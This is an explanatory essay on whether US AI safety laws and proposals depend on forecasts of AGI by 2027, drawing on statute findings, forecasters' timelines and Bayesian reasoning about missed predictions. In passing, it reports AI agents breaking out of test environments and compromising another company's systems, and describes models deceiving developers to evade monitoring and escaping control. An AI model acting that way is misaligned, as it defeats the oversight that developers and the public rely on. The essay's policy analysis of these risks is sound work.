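# How durable are AI safety laws justified by forecasts of imminent AGI?

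## What does it mean for a law to outlast a forecast?

AI safety laws aim to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most advanced systems. Some campaigners for these laws say there is little time to pass them because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, may arrive in or around 2027. Suppose a legislature accepts this argument and requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, but 2027 ends without AGI. In January 2028, a company that always disliked the requirements asks legislators why the law still exists, since they passed it in the belief that AGI was near and that belief turned out to be wrong.

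Some opponents of AI regulation already argue that the case for it rests on unreliable forecasts. Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (R Street Institute, 2026) compares recent warnings from AI researchers to the supposed Mayan prediction that the world would end in 2012, and argues that AI companies should regulate themselves. An article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, accused AI safety campaigners of seeking licences and limits on computing power based on "speculative projections". Opponents' forecasts can also be wrong. The City Journal article relied on a projection that AI progress was slowing, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was estimating that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

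### AGI, timelines and frontier models

There is no agreed test for AGI. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) describes it as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. A forecast quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Lifland and colleagues prefer narrower milestones. One is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. A more demanding one is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AGI is more or less here already.

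A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a careful one spreads probability over many years. Imagine a forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely single year is 2027, but the forecaster sees a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, and the total chance of arrival passes 50% only in 2029. In *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told the story of a race to superhuman AI as if it would happen on schedule. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not) were somewhat later. As late as November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive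 before 2028. Speeches and headlines usually leave out such percentages and shorten the forecast to "AGI by 2027".

AGI is also distinct from a frontier model, which is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several US state laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later rounds of training towards the total. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack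 or in what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A legislature can regulate frontier models and these risks whether or not AGI ever arrives.

A forecast-based justification depends on a prediction about future AI. For example, Lifland and colleagues reason that if superhuman AI researchers are coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or slow development. A capability-based justification depends on what AI systems have already done. In August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting after several developers disclosed that AI agents had broken out of their test environments. In one case, OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. These break-outs would remain a reason for incident reporting even if superhuman AI researchers did not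 arrive in 2027.

Some forecasts also allow for more delay than others. LawAI defends a programme called "radical optionality", under which governments would build expertise, channels of information and legal powers now while avoiding heavy regulation. Its case assumes that there is a real possibility of transformative AI (AI whose effects rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution) within ten years, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. That forecast would not be refuted if transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2027.

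### Where a forecast can sit

A forecast can be written into a statute's operative rules, the parts that impose duties, grant powers and set penalties. The simplest way is to set a date, as when legislators who expect dangerous AI in 2028 write that the duties begin on 1 January 2028. LawAI points out that nobody can pick such a date with confidence, and proposes a trigger instead. In its sample clause, a ban on exporting certain AI models would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated tool exists which can tell whether the law covers a given model. The tool would have to err no more than 1% of the time in either direction and cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation. The trigger ties the rule's start to the technology's arrival, whereas a fixed date would bring the rule into force on schedule even if the technology were early or late. LawAI concedes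 that nothing in the sample wording forces the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration hostile to regulation could hold the law back long after the technology had arrived.

A forecast can also appear in a law's legislative findings, the statements of fact or purpose that a legislature includes to explain why it acted. Shobe (2019), in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, searched almost thirty years of federal statutes and found such passages in a majority of significant bills, usually at the start. They are law, because Congress votes on them and the president signs them, but courts seldom cite them. Political staff write them against the advice of Congress's professional drafters, and the office that compiles the US Code often moves them into notes and sometimes leaves them out. When the facts change, Congress can amend them in a later bill.

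Findings impose no duties, but they may affect how others read the duties that follow. Shobe thinks judges should give them the same weight as the rest of the statute. Stack, in *The Enacted Purposes Canon*, argues that purposes written into a law stop agencies from adopting interpretations at odds with them, which matters most when the president's policy conflicts with those purposes. On that view, a statement of purpose helps entrench a policy. A finding that includes a date is more awkward, because once the date passes, readers can check whether the finding was right.

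The forecast is often missing from the statute and appears only in the arguments people made for the bill in floor speeches, testimony, open letters and opinion columns. Legislatures don't vote on those arguments.

In a hypothetical example, a legislature in 2026 considers three drafts of a bill that would require every developer of a frontier model to publish a safety plan once a year. Draft A ends the duty on 31 December 2027 unless a state office certifies that AGI exists. Draft B has no such condition but opens with a finding that AGI is likely by the end of 2027. Draft C has neither the condition nor the finding, but its sponsor told the chamber that AGI was a year away.

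If 2027 ends without AGI, developers owe nothing under Draft A from January 1, 2028, and opponents don't have to do anything to bring that about. Under Draft B, developers still owe the plan. One sentence at the top of the statute has proved wrong, and a company's lawyers may quote it, but the legislature can delete it without changing the duty. Under Draft C, the statute contains no false sentence, and opponents have only a recording of the sponsor's speech to quote. To get rid of the duty under B or C, opponents must persuade somebody with power over the law.

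### What can happen to the law

Several different things could follow, and people tend to run them together when they predict that a law "won't survive".

| Fate | Who brings it about | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature, by passing a new law | Nothing |
| Weakening amendment | The legislature | The law, with lighter duties, smaller penalties or fewer companies under it |
| Preemption (federal law overrides state law) | Congress, or a federal agency using powers from Congress | The state's text, without effect wherever federal law displaces it |
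| Expiry under a sunset clause (the law ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it) | Nobody; inaction is enough | Nothing |
| Invalidation | A court | The text, all or part of which the authorities can no longer apply |
| Nonenforcement | The authorities, who rarely or never apply the law | The text and every duty in it, on paper |
| Ridicule without legal change | Opponents, commentators, comedians | The text, the duties and the enforcement |

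An ordinary law stays in force unless its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it. A loss of support too small to bring about a repeal might therefore be enough to prevent a renewal.

An amendment can weaken a law or keep it current. Legislators could leave every duty in place but raise the computing threshold until no model met it, which would in effect repeal the law. They could also adjust the threshold because the technology had changed, so the new number alone is not enough to tell whether the law has been weakened. SB 53 provides for the second kind of change by requiring a state department, from January 2027, to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

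Nonenforcement is hard to see from outside. If a regulator has never fined anyone, the companies may be obeying the law or nobody may be checking.

Ridicule is the easiest consequence of a failed forecast to observe, and it matters least in law. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists expired forecasts and explains why each was wrong. It includes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of human-level general intelligence in three to eight years. A failed forecast of AGI by 2027 could easily be added to the list, but this would not change any company's legal duties.

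A law outlasts a forecast if, after the predicted date has passed, its duties still bind companies and the authorities still apply them. A law can meet this standard even if people mock it, but not if it merely remains on the books. If a legislature repeals an AI law in 2029 because compliance costs too much, the failed forecast may not have caused the repeal. The test is whether the legislature would have repealed the law even if nobody had predicted a year for AGI.

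### The worry as an argument

Put as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. The law rests on the forecast.
2. The forecast will be seen to fail.
3. The failure will cost the law support.
4. The lost support will change the law or its enforcement.

If all four premises are true, the law will not survive intact. But the argument depends on every premise, and an argument that needs several plausible premises is weaker than it looks. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These numbers are only illustrations. Even if one of the premises is false, the law could still fall for reasons unrelated to AGI.

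"Rests on" in premise 1 can mean that the law legally depends on the forecast, as in Draft A, or that supporters would not have backed the law without it. Many advocates deny the dependence in both senses. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says that AGI would deserve a great deal of work even if it were merely possible within thirty years. Those are the advocates' own accounts of their reasoning, and the legislators who voted for a particular bill may have expected AGI sooner. *Enough about AI timelines* distinguishes policies that make sense on any timeline from those so delicate that each new forecast upsets them.

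Premise 2 concerns what people believe about the forecast, which can differ from how the forecast actually fared. The invented forecaster who gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would have made no obvious mistake if the year passed without it, but people would probably blame the forecaster anyway. Critics can also declare a forecast wrong before its date. Obsolete reports that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". The forecast period still had more than two years left. Conversely, some people may insist at the end of 2027 that AGI has arrived, since there is no agreed test for it.

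Premise 3 relies on the cry-wolf effect, the tendency of people to heed warnings less after earlier warnings proved false. The law might first lose support among people who had favored it. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post, did not set out to challenge the focus on AI doom at the time, but it proposed a serious rethink if things still felt much the same in 2028. But people can also feel relieved when a forecast date passes without AGI. "Thank God we have more time," the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Obsolete, and someone who feels that way may want to use the extra time to work on stronger rules.

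Premise 4 requires someone to introduce the repeal bill, bring the lawsuit or cut the regulator's budget, and to succeed. The experts Obsolete interviewed worried that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act had become vulnerable as Washington soured on talk of AGI. That vulnerability is political, and the law changes only if someone exploits it.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The text of the statutes will show how far they depend on a date, and the forecasters' own definitions and probabilities will show when anyone could fairly call them wrong. Evidence on how a failed prediction affects public support comes from surveys of opinion about AI and from older cases in which a predicted date came and went. Those cases are the Y2K computer bug, the famines forecast in the 1960s and 1970s, and a series of climate deadlines. The record of legislatures, courts and regulators will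 show whether lost support then affects the law itself.

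## Do any AI safety laws depend on a date for AGI?

Little in the texts of the main US AI safety laws suggests that they rest on a forecast of AGI. California, New York and Illinois have each placed safety duties on the developers of frontier models, and none of those duties depends on whether or when AGI arrives. Congress did write AGI into one provision of the 2026 defence law, but that provision binds the Pentagon, not AI companies, and expires on the last day of 2027. Forecasts matter more to proposals that no legislature has passed.

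### The state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, opens with sixteen findings. In AGORA's copy, none of them contains the term AGI or a year by which any capability is expected. Several describe the present: California leads the world in AI, the technology could bring advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, and the public would trust it more if companies disclosed more.

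In finding (j), the legislature wrote that unless developers take care, "there is concern" that the most advanced AI "could have" abilities that create catastrophic risks, and it listed hacking with AI's help, biological attacks and loss of control. The finding states only a concern about what AI could do, so a year without AGI would not make it false. Somebody who wanted to refute it would have to show that advanced systems can't help with hacking or biological attacks. But because the finding is so hard to refute, it also gives a later legislature little help in deciding whether California still needs the law.

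Finding (o) justifies the law on the basis of AI capabilities. It cites a report that the governor had commissioned and testimony at legislative hearings, both of which "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk. Those advances had already happened, but the legislature was inferring a possible future harm from them. Two other findings concern later developments, without giving a date. According to finding (m), incident reports will help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. According to finding (n), models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too, in which case California may need more legislation.

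Finding (l), which does not concern AGI, is the one most likely to become outdated. In it, the legislature observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. If every developer began to publish thorough reports, a company could argue that reporting no longer needed to be mandatory.

The duties that follow apply to models that companies are building and using now. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe:

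- the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the precautions it takes when a model might cross one
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) against theft

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Every three months or so, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially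 higher catastrophic risk.

These duties apply regardless of when, or whether, a company expects AGI. Legislators also did not have to predict which capabilities would be dangerous, because each large developer sets its own thresholds and must review its framework every year. The dates in SB 53 are administrative. For example, from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

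An earlier California bill, SB 1047, relied more than SB 53 on what future AI might do, rather than on what existing AI had begun to do. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included a finding that future development in AI, without proper human control, might help people create new threats, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The finding gave no year and did not mention AGI. One of Newsom's objections was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He asked a group of experts for advice, and findings (c) and (o) of SB 53 cite their work.

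In March 2026, New York replaced the first version of its RAISE Act with one close to California's SB 53. Findings 7 to 10 of the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeat four of California's findings almost word for word. Finding 7 repeats the "concern" sentence but omits the list of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which makes it even vaguer. None of the four findings mentions AGI or a year, and neither do the bill's definitions or duties.

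New York's duties are stricter in places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

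One date in the New York law could matter by coincidence. From 1 January 2028, the new office must report to the governor and legislative leaders each year and recommend any updates to the law. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the first report will be due just as people are discussing the failed forecast, which will give opponents an opportunity to ask for changes.

Illinois gave even less explanation for its law than either of the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, has no findings section, and its definitions come right after its title. Illinois legislators do sometimes write findings for AI bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from the same two-year session, has a findings section that begins with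 AI's potential to promote innovation. Because SB 315 has no findings, readers have to look outside the statute to learn why the state passed it, and opponents can't point to a stated reason that turned out to be wrong.

SB 315 uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and New York's 72-hour deadline, and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Disclosure statements become compulsory on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin only on 1 January 2028. The delay may have been a concession to companies, or a way to give auditors time to prepare. But legislators who expected AGI in 2027 and wanted this law to protect people from it would probably not have postponed its main safeguards until 2028.

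Supporters were no more specific in public. When the governor signed the bill in July 2026, its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". She was describing what could happen, without giving a year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with sponsors from both parties. The votes don't show what members believed about AGI, but with margins this wide, the bill probably didn't pass only because some of them expected AGI by 2027.

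### A Pentagon committee on AGI

The clearest exception is a section of the annual US defence law for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and plan how commanders could override AI systems. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The section expires on 31 December 2027.

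Forecasts appear in the operative rules only as something for the committee to study. Congress told it to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models "across multiple time horizons", and the committee could do that job equally well whether it concluded that AGI was imminent or twenty years away.

Nothing in the law's text connects its expiry date to a forecast of AGI by 2027. The date goes back at least to the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 with the same deadlines for setting up the committee, reporting and closing down. Rounds called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress changed the name and dropped the definition, so the law requires officials to prepare for AGI but gives no criteria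 for recognising it.

Expiry dates are also common for bodies of this kind. *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), lists two others that the same defence law created. A task force on secure environments for trying out AI ends on 1 January 2030, and a team that assesses the Pentagon's AI models ends on 31 December 2030. The steering committee will close at the end of 2027 whether or not AGI has arrived, unless Congress extends it. If it closes then, that won't be evidence that a failed AGI forecast ended it, because Congress set the date two years earlier.

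It is unclear whether the committee has ever existed. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set it up on time or that it had met. They did not think this was necessarily alarming, since the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either event. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and they warned that its busy members might hand the work to subordinates. They also calculated that it might meet only three or four times before its report was due.

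Nothing published since then appears to settle the matter. In November 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI office, whose head has a seat on the committee, had become harder to follow. The Pentagon had renamed it the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the office's website now listed only two leaders. The report due in January 2027 should give a firmer answer, because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If nobody ever convened the committee, section 1535 will have failed because officials neglected it, before it was known whether the 2027 forecast was right.

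Public descriptions of section 1535 differ widely in how much they emphasise AGI. DefenseScoop put AGI in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told supporters in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the committee would analyse AGI "trajectories and timelines". The one-sentence summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions advanced AI but not AGI. Someone who followed the news coverage would probably overestimate how much the provision's text depends on AGI.

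At least one supporter in Congress avoided tying the committee to a date. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Pentagon, asking it to brief his staff on its plans for the committee within 60 days. He noted that many experts expected AI to match people soon at various tasks, including AI research (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). But he added, "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly," and argued that the Pentagon should prepare for a range of possibilities, which would be just as good an argument in 2028.

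Some in Congress want to drop the time limit. A proposed amendment to the next defence bill, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, would add preparing for AGI to the activities that the Pentagon's AI chief leads under an existing law. Those preparations would become part of the chief's regular work instead of a task for a temporary committee.

### Proposals to ban or slow development

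Proposals to stop or slow AI development have more reason to rely on forecasts, since they would require large sacrifices now to prevent systems that may not exist yet. The most sweeping is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. When Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

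The two sponsors released the bill later that month. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

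The ban would cover more than its name suggests. Vincent notes that people in the field normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that goes beyond human-level general intelligence. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also includes systems that "match" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That is very close to Rounds's definition of AGI, so the bill would ban roughly what others call AGI. It would also ban any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

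A failed forecast would affect the two halves of the bill differently. The ban has no date in it. If superintelligence did not exist by the end of 2027, the ban would have nothing to prohibit yet, much as many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. The pause would be easier to criticize, because it would burden companies from the first day, and they could complain that they had stopped work to avoid a danger that never appeared. The sponsors could reply that the pause had prevented the danger. If a pause had been in force throughout 2027, the absence of superintelligence at the end of the year would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

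The sponsors' stated reasons are mostly about the present. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders argued that AI companies' leaders already admit that they do not fully understand the technology and are losing control of it. In an interview with Cappelletti, he asked whether anyone wanted a superintelligence that could act independently "when it becomes smarter than human beings". In saying "when", he assumed that this will happen, but he did not give a year.

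Some of the bill's supporters made bolder predictions. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Scholz gave no date either, so reaching the end of 2027 without a catastrophe would not disprove the prediction, but opponents could easily count it as a failure anyway.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a narrower law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

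The waiting period is the part of Amodei's plan that depends most on a forecast, because it would matter little unless models contributed substantially to building their successors. But it would start when a company had a much stronger model, whatever the year. If progress slowed, the rule would rarely delay developers.

The table compares these measures as they stood in early December 2026. The last column shows where each one relies on a claim about future AI.

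| Measure | Status | Is AGI named? | Is a date given? | Where the forecast sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | No | None for AI's progress | A finding about threats from future AI |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Only for official reports | Findings about what advanced AI "could" do |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not in findings 7–10 or the duties | Only for official reports | Finding 7, which repeats California's "concern" |
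| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start a year later | No | Only for the start of duties and official reports | Outside the text, in the sponsor's warning of catastrophe |
| Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence law | In force; no public confirmation that the committee exists | Yes, without a definition | Report due 31 January 2027; expires 31 December 2027 | The committee's tasks, as a subject to study |
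| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled in September 2026; not passed | Under another name: it bans AI that matches or exceeds people | None in the sponsors' summary | The purpose of the ban and the pause, and supporters' statements |
| Amodei's plan | Outlined in November 2026 | No listed measure depends on it | No year; a wait of perhaps 60–90 days | The waiting period, which assumes that models will help build stronger ones |

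## When could the AGI-by-2027 forecasts be called wrong?

Forecasts of AGI by 2027 appear mainly in essays, interviews and campaign material, so they have to be judged by the forecasters' own words and numbers. The best known come from *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, from Anthropic, and from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic's forecast is the first that could fairly be called wrong, in about July 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI, *AI 2027* will have missed the year in its title, but Kokotajlo and colleagues gave that outcome a substantial chance in their stated probabilities. Coxon's forecast is worded too loosely to be called wrong by any particular date.

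### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI progresses during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything. They described this as roughly their median guess, but thought the change could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest of those speeds, it would take until the end of 2031. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that in the darker of the two endings AI kills most people in 2030. Human survival through 2027 would therefore not disprove the scenario.

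Lifland also explained that the year came from Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The medians below come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the recent forecasts, AGI means AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually everything.

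| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Even when the scenario came out, then, Lifland thought AGI more likely to arrive after 2030 than before it.

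When the forecasters moved their dates later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in President Trump's second term. AI progress then sped up. In August 2026 the group estimated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and the 35–65% forecast by Lifland and colleagues followed in November. Kokotajlo's latest view, given in the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on 27 November, was that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027". Marcus may still be right about 2027, but by then the forecasters had largely reversed the postponement.

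A simple model in the August update helps to explain why the dates move so easily. It forecasts automated coding, a step before AGI, defined as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the model, AI speeds up those engineers by a factor *u*, and *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that it would have to reach 20, and that *u* − 1 doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it takes 15 months and ends in November 2027. A difference of six weeks in the doubling time is therefore enough to move the milestone from after the deadline to before it.

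In August, the group also made its forecasts conditional. It now predicts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, so a pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would leave the forecasts untested.

### Anthropic's statement and Coxon's warning

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from an AI safety research group, turned this into something people could check. Redwood would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the following:

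- carry out AI research with little or no human help, at least as fast as people could
- do nearly all the remote work in scientific research at most companies and laboratories in the relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI could do the first but not the others, the test would give no clear verdict.

Anthropic gave no probability. Redwood took "we expect" to mean about 50%, though it noted that the company sounded less sure in some other statements. Redwood's own estimate was about 6%. Amodei's wording also varied. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, quotes him in January 2025 calling 2026–2027 "most likely" for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. A month later he wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and "almost certainly no later than 2030", so his firmest deadline is the end of 2030.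 According to Redwood, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like its original forecast.

Anthropic's dates already look hard to meet. Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and concluded that AI would have to automate research engineering almost completely by December 2026. Anthropic never endorsed that schedule, but in August 2026 even Kokotajlo, who expects AGI sooner than most forecasters, put automated coding later, in mid-2027 or early 2028.

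Coxon warned about losing control of AI, which is different from AGI. The R Street Institute, citing the Wall Street Journal, quotes him as saying that on the most aggressive scenarios "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". His resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), gave a later deadline, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that Coxon's colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

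None of these remarks includes a probability. Because Coxon said "could", an uneventful 2027 would not strictly prove him wrong, though many people will remember his warning as a prediction. His former colleague Evan Hubinger was more precise, putting the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That decade runs until September 2036, and even an estimate of 15% would make survival much more likely than extinction.

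The press still uses similar wording. Croxton (2026), in the Defense One article *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Readers who forget the "might" will mistake this for a firm prediction.

### What a missed date proves

Suppose forecaster A gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gave it 10%. If AGI does not arrive, then A had given that outcome a probability of 0.5 and B had given it 0.9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the odds on A's view over B's change by the ratio of those numbers:

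0.5 / 0.9 = 5/9

Someone who first thought A and B equally likely to be right should now favour B by nine to five, which leaves A with a 36% chance. A is less credible but far from refuted. A's chance would fall to zero only if A had been certain that AGI would arrive.

If AGI did arrive, the odds in favor of A would rise fivefold (0.5/0.1), and A's chance would go up to 83%. In this example, AGI's arrival would be much stronger evidence for A than its absence would be for B.

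Repeated misses are stronger evidence against a forecaster than a single miss. If A and B each made the same forecast four periods in a row and AGI never came, the odds on A would fall to (5/9)⁴, or about a tenth, of their original value. A forecaster who says every year that AGI has an even chance of arriving within twelve months deserves less trust after each miss.

The factors are similar for real disagreements. With Anthropic at 50% and Redwood at 6%, a miss would multiply the odds of Anthropic's view against Redwood's by 0.5/0.94, or 0.53. In the debate that Patel hosted, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median for full automation is 2040, put it at around 20%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, the factor would be 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, and nobody could apply it until the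 end of 2028.

A missed date can also raise the chance a forecaster gives to AGI arriving the following year. The invented forecaster in the first section gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 15% chance of arriving in 2028. If it hasn't arrived by January 2028 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance for 2028 rises to 15/75, or 20%, the same chance the forecaster originally gave to AGI arriving during 2027.

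When Forethought's essay was written, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AGI, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. The essay says that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". It predicts that some people will complain when 2027 passes, because so many news outlets presented the scenario as a firm prediction.

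### Who would decide whether AGI had arrived?

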